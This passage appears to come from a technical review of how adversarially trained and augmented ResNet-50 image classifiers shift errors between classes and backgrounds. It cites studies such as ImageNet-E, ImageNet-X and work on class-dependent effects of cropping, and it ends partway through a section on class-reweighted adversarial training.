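More recent methods mostly represent images with networks like CLIP, which place images and text in a shared space so that a photograph lies close to a sentence that describes it. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) used such a network in *Domino* to find failing subgroups and describe them in words. They also built a test for methods of this kind, with 1,235 cases in which they knew the failing subgroup in advance, for example because they had made it rare in the training data or given it wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the subgroups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

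Yu and colleagues' method, which looks for high-loss images that are close neighbours in the shared space, did better than Domino on 886 similar cases. Depending on the type of case, 47% to 61% of its ten highest-ranked images belonged to the known subgroup, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. These methods still miss many subgroups that researchers planted, so failing to find a subgroup is weak evidence that there isn't one.

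Using one model's errors to form subgroups can bias a comparison between a standard model and a robust one. Domino forms subgroups this way, so its subgroups for the standard model are the ones where that model happens to look worst. Measuring both models on those subgroups would favour the robust model, and measuring them on the robust model's subgroups would favour the standard model.

Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, form their groups without using the errors. They subtract the average position of each class in the shared space from the positions of its images, because the main object otherwise dominates the description. The result mostly reflects the surroundings. They then cluster the images and have a second model describe what ten images from each cluster have in common. In photographs of 93 dog breeds, one cluster showed dogs lying on furniture indoors.

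Subtracting the class average would also help with ImageNet's small classes, because a cluster can contain images from many classes. A researcher could divide all 50,000 validation images into a few dozen kinds of surroundings, each with enough images for a precise error rate, and then test both models on the same clusters. Neither model would have been trained on these images. No study seems to have done this for a standard and a robust ResNet-50.

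On images of military vehicles, whose surroundings vary less, the method gave several clusters overlapping descriptions, and Alblas and colleagues do not consider it ready for fully automated use. Using CLIP as a third network also does not guarantee a neutral comparison, because its features might be closer to the standard model's than to the robust model's. A researcher would need to check that another feature extractor leads to the same conclusion.

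Other methods start with a description and then look for images that fit it. *HiBug2* (2025) contrasts this approach with methods that cluster failures first and name the clusters afterwards. *GH-ESD* (2025) has a language model propose reasons for failure and then tests each one statistically against the errors, though for locating and outlining objects rather than classifying images. Stating the hypothesis first makes it harder to mistake a chance cluster of errors for a real weakness. The tiger cat result suggests the hypothesis that the robust model depends more on familiar backgrounds than the standard model does, which researchers can test by changing the backgrounds.

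## Testing whether robust models fail more when backgrounds change

In Barlow's results, the robust model misclassified tiger cats mostly when there was no greenery behind them. The model may use greenery to recognise the cat, or photographs with greenery may simply be easier for other reasons. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by keeping the object and changing the background.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, ran tests of this kind on ten ResNet-18s and ten ResNet-50s, all robust models from the transfer-learning family. Each architecture has five models trained at ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five at ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The robust ResNet-50s have clean accuracies from 54.53% to 74.14%, compared with 75.80% for the standard ResNet-50.

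### Pasting objects onto new backgrounds

ImageNet-9 sorts some of ImageNet's photographs into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects. *Noise or Signal* (2020) introduced altered versions of these photographs to measure how much models use backgrounds. In the Mixed-Same version, each object appears on a background from another image in the same group. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from an image chosen at random. Both versions contain pasted objects, so any loss of accuracy from the pasting should be about the same in each. The background gap is a model's accuracy on Mixed-Same minus its accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

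Nine of the ten ℓ2 models had a larger background gap than the standard models, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ models did, which is what we would expect if ℓ∞ training had no consistent effect. However, the gaps tended to grow with the budget under both norms.

The ResNet-50 trained at ℓ2 *ε* = 5 lost 18.9% of its Mixed-Same accuracy when the backgrounds became random, while the standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7%. These losses are relative, so the same drop in percentage points is a larger loss for a model with a lower starting accuracy, but that can't explain the whole difference. On ordinary ImageNet images, this robust model has 74% of the standard model's accuracy. If that ratio also held on Mixed-Same, its loss in percentage points would still be about 1.4 times the standard model's.

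A general loss of accuracy could also widen the gap in percentage points. *Noise or Signal* found that more accurate models tend to depend less on backgrounds, so a less accurate standard model would probably depend on them more. The 20 models and their baselines include a rough control for this, because the standard ResNet-18 has a clean accuracy of 69.79% and the ResNet-50 trained at ℓ2 *ε* = 1 has 70.43%. If the robust ResNet-50 still had the larger gap, lower accuracy would be a less likely explanation, though the two architectures differ. Moayeri and colleagues do not discuss this pair.

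The researchers also tested the models on Waterbirds, a dataset that combines cut-out birds with photographs of places, where the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching kind of background, but only half do in the test set. The researchers kept each network's features fixed, trained a new final layer on this data, and compared accuracy on birds with matching and mismatched backgrounds. All ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models had a larger accuracy gap than the standard model of the same architecture.

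This result depends on the new final layer as well as on the robust features. Using the background helps a layer fit the training set, and a layer trained on other data might use it less. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), a standard ResNet-50 classified 92% of objects correctly on a black background but only 86% on random backgrounds. Retraining just its final layer on images with random backgrounds significantly improved its accuracy on such images, so the network already had useful features of the objects but gave the background too much weight. Waterbirds mostly measures what a new layer learns from a network's features, which may differ from what the original 1,000-class model does.

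ImageNet-9 uses the original models but counts any answer in the right broad group as correct, so a model that switches from "tiger cat" to "tabby" when the background changes would not lose accuracy.

Moayeri and colleagues got broadly the same results when they repeated their experiments on ten robust Wide ResNet-50s and on five other architectures trained at ℓ2 *ε* = 3. The background gap, in percentage points, was 50% larger for the Wide ResNet-50 trained at ℓ2 *ε* = 5 than for the standard one. But some robust models had smaller gaps than the standard model, and in some cases ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds.

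### Adding noise to the object or its surroundings

Another way to find out which part of a photograph a model uses is to cover one part with random noise and measure the loss of accuracy. If noise on the object lowers accuracy by 30 points and noise on the background lowers it by 10, the model is more sensitive to the object. Moayeri and colleagues used two datasets for this:

- **RIVAL10** contains images from 20 ImageNet classes, sorted into ten categories, with an outline of each object. The models need a new final layer for the ten categories. The measure is called relative foreground sensitivity.
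- **Salient ImageNet-1M** covers all of ImageNet and marks the regions that contain core features. The models keep their original 1,000 classes. The measure is called relative core sensitivity.

Both measures compare the two drops in accuracy and adjust for the model's overall robustness to noise. A lower score means the model is less sensitive to the object relative to the background.

The scores fell on both datasets as the ℓ2 budget rose, but only on RIVAL10 as the ℓ∞ budget rose. Salient ImageNet-1M is more relevant for comparing the two ResNet-50s because it tests the original classifiers on their original task. Its results don't support the claim that ℓ∞ training makes a model rely more on backgrounds.

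Salient ImageNet's core regions come from the features of a robust network, which could bias the comparison as it did in Barlow. Here, though, the bias should work in the opposite direction and raise robust models' scores, because noise on regions important to one robust network should hurt a similar network most. The ℓ2 models' scores fell anyway, so the choice of network is unlikely to have caused the result.

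### What ObjectNet and ImageNet-C can show

Pasted objects and patches of noise look unnatural, so Moayeri and colleagues also used ObjectNet, a dataset of household objects that workers photographed in their homes. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet, but its objects often appear against unusual backgrounds. For comparison, they used ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions to ordinary ImageNet images. The corruptions degrade both the object and the background but leave the object in its usual surroundings.

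Moayeri and colleagues divided each model's accuracy on ImageNet-C and ObjectNet by its accuracy on ImageNet. The ImageNet-C ratio was roughly constant across models, while the ObjectNet ratio was lower for the robust ones. They concluded that robust models cope worse with a change in the data only when it breaks the link between objects and their surroundings. They argue that general weakness alone would have lowered the ImageNet-C ratio too.

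The ObjectNet ratio is weak evidence by itself, because it also falls when a model loses the same number of points on both datasets. For example, if accuracy dropped 13 points on each, from 76% to 63% on ImageNet and from 38% to 25% on ObjectNet, the ratio would fall from 0.50 to about 0.40. A better test would compare the robust model's ObjectNet accuracy with that of standard models that have the same ImageNet accuracy.

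The ImageNet-C ratio is also an imperfect control, because adversarial training may help with some corruptions. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that robust networks learn smoother filters, which block pixel-level noise. A robust model could therefore lose accuracy on corrupted images because it is weaker overall, but regain some because it resists noise. The two effects could cancel and leave the ratio constant.

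Besides changing backgrounds, ObjectNet shows objects rotated and from unusual viewpoints. Moayeri and colleagues count these as changes to spurious features only, but turning a chair on its side or photographing it from above changes its outline, which is part of the object. A robust model that has more trouble with rotation than a standard model would have a lower ObjectNet ratio even if it ignored backgrounds.

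### Separating backgrounds from size, position and rotation

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, changed these properties one at a time. They started with 4,352 photographs from 373 animal classes and used an image generator to edit the background or the object. They then compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one from the transfer-learning family, whose budget they do not state. On the unedited photographs, the standard model had 92.69% accuracy and the robust model 81.96%. These are the losses in percentage points after each change:

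| Change | Standard model | Robust model | Extra loss for robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler background | 7.30 | 4.75 | −2.55 |
| More complex background | 13.35 | 13.62 | 0.27 |
| Random ImageNet background | 13.34 | 15.25 | 1.91 |
| Object shrunk to 5% of the image | 21.26 | 25.51 | 4.25 |
| Object shrunk and moved | 26.46 | 32.51 | 6.05 |
| Object rotated | 25.12 | 31.96 | 6.84 |
| Leopard-print background | 35.52 | 56.91 | 21.39 |

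Random backgrounds lowered the robust model's accuracy slightly more than the standard model's, which is consistent with the ImageNet-9 results. But shrinking, moving or rotating the object produced a much larger difference between the models. The robust model's low accuracy on ObjectNet could therefore come at least as much from viewpoint and rotation as from backgrounds.

The extra loss of 1.91 points is also small compared with the variation among standard networks. A standard EfficientNet-B0, with almost the same clean accuracy as the standard ResNet-50, lost 15.64 points on random backgrounds, more than the robust ResNet-50 did. But none of the 14 standard networks in the main comparison lost as much as the robust model when the object was small, moved or rotated. In a separate comparison of ResNet-50s trained at different ℓ2 budgets, Li and colleagues found that the losses grew with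 the budget.

"Background reliance" can mean that a model needs the usual background as a clue, or that it is distracted by a strong pattern behind the object. In *ImageNet-E*, the robust model lost over 21 points more than the standard one with leopard print and with a checked pattern, and 16 points more with a pattern of trigrams (sets of three broken or unbroken lines). It lost less than the standard model when the background was simplified. This looks more like distraction than a missing clue, although a simplified background may still contain some of the original scene.

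*ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) generated new backgrounds from text descriptions and again found that robust ResNets lost a lot of accuracy. Its starting images favour standard models, because the researchers chose photographs that a group of standard networks, including a ResNet-50, mostly classified correctly. Comparing how much accuracy each model loses when the background changes is therefore more informative than comparing their scores directly.

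The same study found that robust models trained at larger budgets did better on backgrounds designed to cause errors. Malik and colleagues designed these backgrounds to fool a standard ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell to 2.0%, while the other standard networks scored between 14% and 32%. Backgrounds designed to fool one network may work less well on a network with different features. In *ImageNet-E*, Li and colleagues designed such backgrounds using another classifier, and the robust model lost 37.87 points of accuracy while the standard model lost 29.92. Robust training therefore doesn't reliably protect a model against backgrounds designed to cause errors.

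*Corner Cases* (2025) cites the finding that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features, and notes that it is less clear how well the remedies work when the object's size and position change.

### Why adversarial training could favour backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues use a linear model to explain how defending against attacks could make a network rely more on spurious features. The model predicts a number *y* as a weighted sum of the features *x*, with weights *θ*. Its error without an attack is *r* = *y* − ⟨*x*, *θ*⟩. An attacker who adds *δ* to the features changes the prediction by ⟨*δ*, *θ*⟩.

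Hölder's inequality limits this change to *ε* times the dual norm of the weights, and the attacker can reach the limit in whichever direction makes the error worse. The worst squared error is therefore

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big(y-\langle x+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|r|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

If the features and the label noise are Gaussian, *r* is Gaussian too. With *σ* for its standard deviation, the average size of *r* is *σ*√(2/π), so the average worst-case loss is

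$$L=\sigma^2+2\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma\|\theta\|_q+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the other two penalise the dual norm of the weights. For an ℓ2 attack, the dual norm is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For an ℓ∞ attack, it is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

Take one core feature and one spurious feature, each with a variance of 1 and with a correlation of 0.9 between them. The true label equals the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the model gives the core feature a weight of *a* and the spurious feature a weight of *b*, its ordinary loss is

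$$\sigma^2=(a-1)^2+b^2+1.8(a-1)b+0.01$$

Without an attacker, using only the core feature, with weights (1, 0), gives a loss of 0.01. Splitting the weight equally, with (0.5, 0.5), raises the loss to 0.06.

Under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5, the core-only model, with a norm of 1, has a loss of 0.01 + 0.08 + 0.25 = 0.340. The mixed model, with a norm of 0.71, has a loss of 0.060 + 0.138 + 0.125 = 0.323. The mixed model makes larger errors on ordinary data, but its loss under attack is lower because its smaller norm means the attacker can change its prediction less.

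| Attack | Core only (1, 0) | Mixed (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| ℓ2, *ε* = 0.5 | 0.340 | 0.323 |
| ℓ∞, *ε* = 0.5 | 0.340 | 0.505 |
| ℓ∞, *ε* = 0.5, spurious feature three times as large | 0.340 | 0.301 |

Splitting the weight gives no protection against the ℓ∞ attack, because the absolute weights still add up to 1. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by the full budget, while an ℓ2 attacker has to divide the budget between them.

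The last row shows the exception. If the spurious feature's values are three times as large, the model needs only a third of the weight to use it as much as before. The absolute weights then add up to 0.67, and the mixed model wins again. The attacker's budget is unchanged but is now small relative to the spurious feature.

The best weights against the ℓ2 attack are about 0.69 and 0.25, rather than an equal split, and give a loss of 0.264. The best model that uses only the core feature has a weight of about 0.93 and a loss of 0.322. This confirms that the spurious feature helps, and that the mixed model did not have a lower loss merely because its weights were smaller.

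If the two features become unrelated, the best mixed model's ordinary loss rises from 0.029 to 0.169, while the best core-only model's loss stays at 0.015. In simulations with two core and three spurious features, Moayeri and colleagues likewise found that robust models using all the features were more vulnerable to broken correlations than robust models using only the core features.

The difference between the norms in this model resembles the one in their experiments, where ℓ2 training had the more consistent effect. To explain why ℓ∞ training lowered core sensitivity on RIVAL10 but not on Salient ImageNet-1M, they suggest that backgrounds act as larger features in RIVAL10. RIVAL10 has only ten categories, and the backgrounds differ greatly between them, so turning one background into another takes a large change. With the 1,000 classes in Salient ImageNet-1M, a small change may be enough.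 This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure the features' size in either dataset.

Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes the core and spurious features are separate parts of the input. This assumption fits an object and its background fairly well, but not colour, which may be a clue in both. The theory also describes a model that predicts a number from fixed features, whereas a ResNet-50 learns its own features and classifies images. The theory shows that adversarial training can encourage reliance on backgrounds, but it does not estimate how many ImageNet errors this causes.

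Moayeri and colleagues also found support for this mechanism when they tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green according to their class and trained ordinary ResNet-18s on them. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the better the networks withstood attacks on test images with the same tints. Accuracy under attack improved by up to four times as much as clean accuracy. This suggests that a clue unrelated to the object can help a model resist attacks, as long as the clue remains reliable.

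### More shape and less texture

These results seem to conflict with evidence that robust models rely more on an object's shape. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* found that robust ImageNet networks have a strong bias toward shape over texture. These networks also did better than standard ones on silhouettes and on stylised images, in which an artistic style replaces the original texture. Silhouettes have no scenery, so a model that needs the usual background should do badly on them.

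But shape versus texture is a different question from object versus background. A cat and the forest behind it both have large shapes and fine detail. A small adversarial perturbation can disturb fine fur patterns more easily than an outline or a large green area. A robust model may therefore rely less on the cat's texture and more on both its outline and the greenery. This would explain why it does well on silhouettes but still loses more accuracy when the background changes.

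The same explanation fits the results for small and rotated objects. Shrinking an object makes its outline harder to see, and rotating it changes the outline's orientation, so a model that relies on shape could lose more accuracy in both cases. Li and colleagues also found that a model trained on stylised images, without adversarial training, lost more accuracy on very small objects than the standard model did. They suspect it relied too heavily on shape, since it mistook a small sea urchin for an acorn.

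*Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) notes that robust models with a stronger shape bias tend to be less accurate on ordinary photographs. A model that discards texture loses information it needs to tell similar dog breeds apart, so it can confuse them against any background.

### Which ordinary photographs fail

Background tests measure how a model's accuracy changes when someone edits a photograph, not how often an unusual background causes an error in ImageNet's own photographs. Most of those presumably show objects in familiar surroundings, where relying on the background may even help a model classify them correctly.

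The figures from *ImageNet-E* allow a rough estimate of how much of the robust model's extra error could come from backgrounds. The robust model was 10.7 points less accurate than the standard one on the original photographs, and 12.6 points less accurate when every photograph had a random background. If a fifth of the original backgrounds were already as unhelpful as random ones, the robust model would still be about 10.3 points less accurate on the other four-fifths, so most of its extra errors would be on animals in suitable surroundings. This estimate covers only animal classes and assumes that naturally unusual backgrounds affect the models in the same way as random ones.

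*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) tested this on unedited photographs. The researchers used an ℓ2 *ε* = 3 ResNet-50 to find spurious features, such as water around otters, in 357 ImageNet classes. They ranked each class's validation images by the strength of these features and compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked images. All 89 models tested were 10 to 30 points less accurate on the lowest-ranked images, where the spurious features were weakest.

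To account for differences in general accuracy, Wang and colleagues fitted a line that predicted each model's accuracy on the lowest-ranked images from its accuracy on the highest-ranked ones. As a group, the robust ResNets fell furthest below this line. They therefore did worse without the usual clues than their accuracy with those clues would predict. (The paper's introduction describes the robust models as the least biased, which contradicts its detailed results.)

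This test comes closer than the others to an accuracy-matched comparison, but it has the same weakness as Barlow. The ranking uses the features of a robust ResNet-50, and that choice could explain part of the robust models' shortfall.

Wang and colleagues also found that the classes that lost the most accuracy when the clues were missing were largely the same across models. The average correlation between two models' accuracy gaps across classes was 0.69. Some of this correlation may come from testing every model on the same few photographs. With ten images at each end of the ranking, the standard error of one class's gap is about 18 percentage points at 80% accuracy, and one difficult photograph can affect many models at once. Still, the result suggests that adversarial training worsens existing weaknesses more than it creates new ones.

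Models that rely more on backgrounds do not always make more errors on photographs with unusual backgrounds. In 15.7% of the classes, models did worse when the spurious feature was strong. For "car wheel", their average accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the ten images with the strongest spurious features than on the ten with the weakest. The photographs with the strongest features often show a large part of a car, which also belongs to other ImageNet classes. In the five classes with the most extreme reversals, 80% of the images with the strongest spurious features contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of those with the weakest. A model that relies more on context could therefore misclassify a car wheel in its most familiar setting, possibly by naming another object in the photograph.

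For tiger cats, researchers could cut out cats photographed indoors and paste them onto both grass and other indoor backgrounds. If pasting the cats onto grass corrected many more of the robust model's errors than the standard model's, the robust model would depend more on greenery than the standard model. Researchers should also record how often each model changes its answer from "tabby" to "tiger cat". If most corrections were of this kind, the background would mainly affect which of two similar labels the model chooses.

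## Whether other robustness methods move errors

Many changes to training can make an image classifier more reliable. Adversarial training is one, and a milder one is data augmentation, which randomly alters the training photographs, such as by cropping or recolouring them. If augmentation also moves errors between classes or kinds of image, such shifts are not unique to adversarial training.

### The same weaknesses in 2,200 models

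For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) had people label all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 12,000 training images. Annotators compared each photograph with three typical ones from its class and marked how it differed, choosing from sixteen factors: pose, background, colour, pattern, shape, texture, a smaller or larger object, brighter or darker lighting, a partial view, an object or a person in the way, several objects, an unusual style such as a sketch, and an unusual subcategory such as a rare breed. Most photographs differed in several ways, so the researchers kept one main factor per image, the one closest in meaning to the annotator's written explanation.

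They then calculated each factor's error ratio, which is the model's error rate on images with that factor divided by its overall error rate. The standard ResNet-50 has its highest ratio, 2.48, on unusual texture. But texture is the main factor in only 283 validation images, so these images account for about 1.4% of the model's errors. Pose is the main factor in 15,031 images, so it accounts for more than a fifth of the errors even though its ratio is only about 0.75.

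Youbi Idrissi and colleagues analysed about 2,200 models and found much the same weaknesses in all kinds of model. Most did badly on unusual subcategories, textures and shapes, on blocked objects, and on images with several objects. A model's overall accuracy predicted its accuracy on each factor well. Label errors may explain part of this agreement, because ImageNet's original labels are also wrong most often on the factors where models do badly.

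The study does not show whether adversarially trained models fit the pattern, because it reports no separate results for them. Its group of "robustness interventions" combines very different methods, including AutoAugment, a form of data augmentation, and AdvProp, which uses adversarial images to improve ordinary accuracy. Anyone with the public checkpoints could add the two ResNet-50s to the plots of factor accuracy against overall accuracy. If the robust model fell well below the other models' trend on one factor, its lower overall accuracy probably would not explain the gap.

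Such a test would have to account for how the labels define "typical" photographs and for how rare some factors are. The typical photographs are those that a standard ResNet-50 classified correctly with the most confidence, and a robust model may be most confident on different ones. Style is the main factor in only 44 images, so its error ratio has a standard error of about 0.3. Counting every image on which the annotator ticked style raises the number of images to 574.

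### Spill-over effects of augmentation

To isolate the effect of augmentation, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50s that differed only in the strength of one augmentation and the random seed. These are the main changes they describe as the augmentation became stronger:

| Augmentation | Error ratio fell | Error ratio rose |
|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | Pose, pattern, partial view | Subcategory, smaller object, background |
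| Random colour changes | Colour, darker, larger object | Pose |
| Blurring | Texture, subcategory, colour | Pose |

They conclude that augmentation has spill-over effects, since colour changes, for example, have nothing to do with pose. However, a general change in accuracy could produce nearly all of these results, because error ratios move towards 1 when error rises uniformly and away from 1 when it falls uniformly.

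Cropping usually improves average accuracy. If it lowers error from 25.35% to 23.21% and every kind of image improves by the same 2.14 points, a subcategory ratio of 1.80 rises to 1.87 and a pose ratio of 0.75 falls to 0.73. The model would seem to have become worse at unusual subcategories and better at unusual poses, although it improved equally on both.

Strong colour changes and blurring probably lower accuracy, which would have the opposite effect. In these models, pose and pattern have ratios below 1, and the other factors in the table have ratios above 1. Every change in the table is therefore in the direction expected from a general change in accuracy, except the one for partial views under cropping. Cropping prepares a model most directly for partial views, so that improvement is probably real.

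### How cropping harms single classes

A general change in accuracy cannot explain the large effects on single classes. Cropping usually takes a random part of a training photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it to full size. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50s with different minimum crop sizes and averaged the results of 20 models at each setting. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

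A 22-point fall in accuracy means 11 more errors among a class's 50 validation images. With 20 models per setting, differences between random seeds are unlikely to explain it. But these are extreme examples. In a statistical test at the 95% level, 4.5% of classes failed to benefit from cropping.

Changes unrelated to image content can have similar effects. Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small, did not help 30.3% of classes in the same test. A fair comparison of a standard and a robust model therefore needs the same weight decay and augmentation in both. Otherwise, some of the difference between classes may come from those settings.

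No single crop setting is best for every class. Average accuracy was 77.14% with the usual 8% limit, and would have been 79.37% with the best setting chosen separately for each class. No single model reaches the higher figure, which is also somewhat optimistic because Balestriero and colleagues chose the settings and measured the accuracy on the same images.

In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) explain the harm by looking at pairs of classes. Cropping a photograph of a car may leave only a wheel, but the training label is still "car". The network therefore learns to predict "car" for pictures of wheels, and accuracy on the class "car wheel" falls. Colour changes can have the same effect on classes that differ mainly in colour or texture. For example, a recoloured orange could look like a lemon.

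This explains why one obvious remedy failed. Balestriero and colleagues turned off cropping for the classes it harmed, but those classes still got worse. If cars are still cropped and wheels are not, then a close-up of a wheel in the training set is even more likely to carry the label "car". Kirichenko and colleagues instead reduced cropping for the classes that attracted the most additional wrong answers, such as "car" in this example. They compared the two remedies on the 50 classes that cropping harmed most:

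| Training | Accuracy on the 50 classes | Accuracy on all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Usual cropping for every class | 53.93% | 76.79% |
| No cropping for harmed classes | 43.02% | 76.11% |
| Adjusted cropping for 50 classes that attract errors | 56.34% | 76.68% |

Adversarial training might harm classes in a similar way. Its inner step often pushes a training image towards a neighbouring class while keeping the original label. If the network then learns to give that label to the neighbour's ordinary images, the neighbour loses accuracy. Nobody seems to have tested this on the two ResNet-50s. A researcher could count how many images of other classes each model wrongly assigns to each class. If this is the mechanism, the classes that lose the most accuracy should lose it mainly to classes that the robust model wrongly predicts more often than the standard model does.

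*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that another remedy, which treats training as a game between two players, reduced these effects on five datasets. The paper measures them by the gap between the best and worst classes, which leaves out the classes in between.

### How much of the harm comes from ambiguous labels

Some of these errors are answers that fit the image but differ from its ImageNet label. Kirichenko and colleagues checked for this with the ReaL labels, a revised set in which people approved every label that fits an image. An answer counts as correct if it matches any of them.

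With the original labels, accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 63% at a mild crop setting to 47% at the strongest. With the revised labels, the strongest setting gave the highest accuracy for that class. Over the 50 classes that cropping harmed most according to the original labels, the average drop in accuracy was 5 points with those labels and 1 point with the revised ones.

That comparison somewhat exaggerates the role of labels, because the researchers chose the 50 classes by their losses under the original labels. A fairer measure is the number of classes that lost more than 4 points, which fell from 83 under the original labels to 37 under the revised ones, so ambiguous labels explain a little over half of the serious cases. No class lost more than 11 points under the revised labels.

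Kirichenko and colleagues also sorted the confusions that increased most with strong cropping. They left out animals, whose labels contain more mistakes.

| Relation between the two classes | Share of confusions | Example | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar kinds of object | 53% | Mailbag labelled "purse" | 12.8 points |
| Objects that appear together | 21% | Academic gown labelled "mortarboard" | 18.4 points |
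| Nearly the same meaning | 16% | "Sunglass" labelled "sunglasses" | 13.0 points |
| Unrelated | 10% | Bath towel labelled "pillow" | 4.4 points |

The list includes two of the classes on which adversarially trained models scored lowest, velvet and the maillot swimsuit. Strong cropping increased confusion between ImageNet's two maillot classes by 15 points, and the model labelled more velvet images "purse" or "necklace". These classes may be sensitive to almost any change in training, so large drops in accuracy on them would be weak evidence of an effect specific to adversarial training.

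The number of training images also seems to matter. ImageNet has 104 classes with fewer training images than the rest, and 21% of these were among the classes that cropping harmed most. That group contains at most 10% of all classes, because Kirichenko and colleagues built it from two lists of 50. ImageNet's class imbalance may therefore have more influence than its small size suggests.

### Adversarially trained models among 48 ResNet-50s

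Gavrikov and Keuper, in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ImageNet models that all use the ResNet-50 architecture but differ in training. The collection includes an ordinary baseline, models with various augmentations, models trained on stylised images, and adversarially trained models with a range of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. They measured three kinds of bias:

- **Shape bias.** The model classifies images whose shape and texture come from different classes, such as a bear with the surface of a clock. Shape bias is the share of its correct answers that match the shape. The baseline scores 0.21 and people score 0.96.
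- **Spectral bias.** The model classifies images that keep only coarse detail (low frequencies) or only fine detail (high frequencies). The score is its accuracy on these images divided by its accuracy on ordinary ones.
- **Critical band.** Noise harms recognition more at some scales of detail than at others. The critical band is the range of scales where the model is most sensitive to it.

Gavrikov and Keuper compared these biases with accuracy on ordinary images, corrupted or unusually hard images, artistic versions such as sketches and cartoons, and images under adversarial attack. No single bias predicted accuracy in all four cases, and adversarially trained models often followed a different trend from the other models.

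Across all 48 models, those with more shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary images. But among the models without adversarial training, shape bias was related only to accuracy on artistic images. Much of the overall trend probably comes from the adversarially trained models, which tend to have more shape bias and lower accuracy. Within that group, accuracy rose and then fell as shape bias increased. Models with a shape bias of about 0.5 had the best results on artistic images and under attack.

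The adversarially trained models also made almost no use of fine detail. Across the whole collection, models that could use some fine detail tended to do better on everything except adversarial attacks, although the benefit levelled off. Even the model that used fine detail most recognised only 9% of images from fine detail alone. The study does not report errors for individual classes, so it cannot show whether using so little fine detail makes robust models confuse similar dog breeds more often.

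Shape also differs from coarse detail. The model trained on stylised images had a shape bias of 0.81, but it scored 0.56 on images with only coarse detail, below the baseline's 0.63. So if the robust ResNet-50 loses more accuracy than the standard one when an object rotates or shrinks, a high shape bias is only one possible reason.

These differences make it risky to apply the ImageNet-X results for "robustness interventions" to adversarial training. Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge as a limitation that all their adversarially trained models used the same settings apart from the attack. Those settings could partly explain the apparent effects of adversarial training.

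### Adversarial training that protects weak classes

Researchers have also tried to make adversarial training less uneven. The simplest method gives each class its own weight in the training loss:

$$\sum_c \gamma_c L_c(\theta)$$

Here *L_c* is the average loss on attacked images of class *c*, and *γ_c* is the class's weight. A larger weight makes errors on that class more costly. Benz and colleagues start with a weight of 1 for every class and update the weights after each pass through the training data:

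$$\gamma_c \leftarrow \gamma_c+\begin{cases}0.05 & \text{if } a_c\le \bar a\\ -0.05 & \text{if } a_c>\bar a\end{cases}$$

A class with accuracy *a_c* at or below the mean *ā* gains weight, and a class above the mean loses it. They tested the rule on a ResNet-56 with CIFAR-10:

| Adversarially trained model | Equal weights | Adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Overall clean accuracy | 78.9% | 75% |
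| Worst class, clean accuracy | About 30 points below average | About 10 points below average |
| Overall robust accuracy | 48.8% | 40.2% |
| Worst class, robust accuracy | More than 30 points below average | About 15 points below average |

On ordinary images, accuracy on the worst class rose from about 49% to 65%, while the other nine classes lost about 6 points on average. Under attack, the weakest class gained about 7 points and the others lost about 10. The rule narrowed the gap between classes in both cases, but much of the narrowing came from lower accuracy on the better classes.

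Giving one important class a large fixed weight can reduce overall accuracy even more. In training without attacks, Benz and colleagues raised the weight of cats from 1 to 10. Accuracy on cats rose from 83.7% to 84.1%, but overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 90.8%. With a weight of 100, accuracy on cats reached 97.0%, but overall accuracy fell to 60.9%, and the other nine classes averaged about 57%.

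Benz and colleagues report no test of the rule on ImageNet, and it would probably need changes to work there. The published rule changes a class's weight by 0.05 whether the class is 1 point or 30 points from the mean, and it has no lower limit. A class that stayed above the mean for 20 passes would reach a weight of zero, and if it stayed there longer, the training would reward errors on it. Some ImageNet classes are so easy that they might stay above the mean for much of the 90 passes used to train the public robust ResNet-50s in the transfer-learning family.

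Another method gives each class its own perturbation budget. Training a class against larger attacks pushes its boundary away from its own images and closer to those of neighbouring classes. The DAFA method of Lee and colleagues adjusts both budgets and loss weights according to how close the classes are.

Training can also aim directly at the worst class:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{w}\ \sum_c w_c L_c(\theta),\qquad w_c\ge 0,\quad \sum_c w_c=1$$

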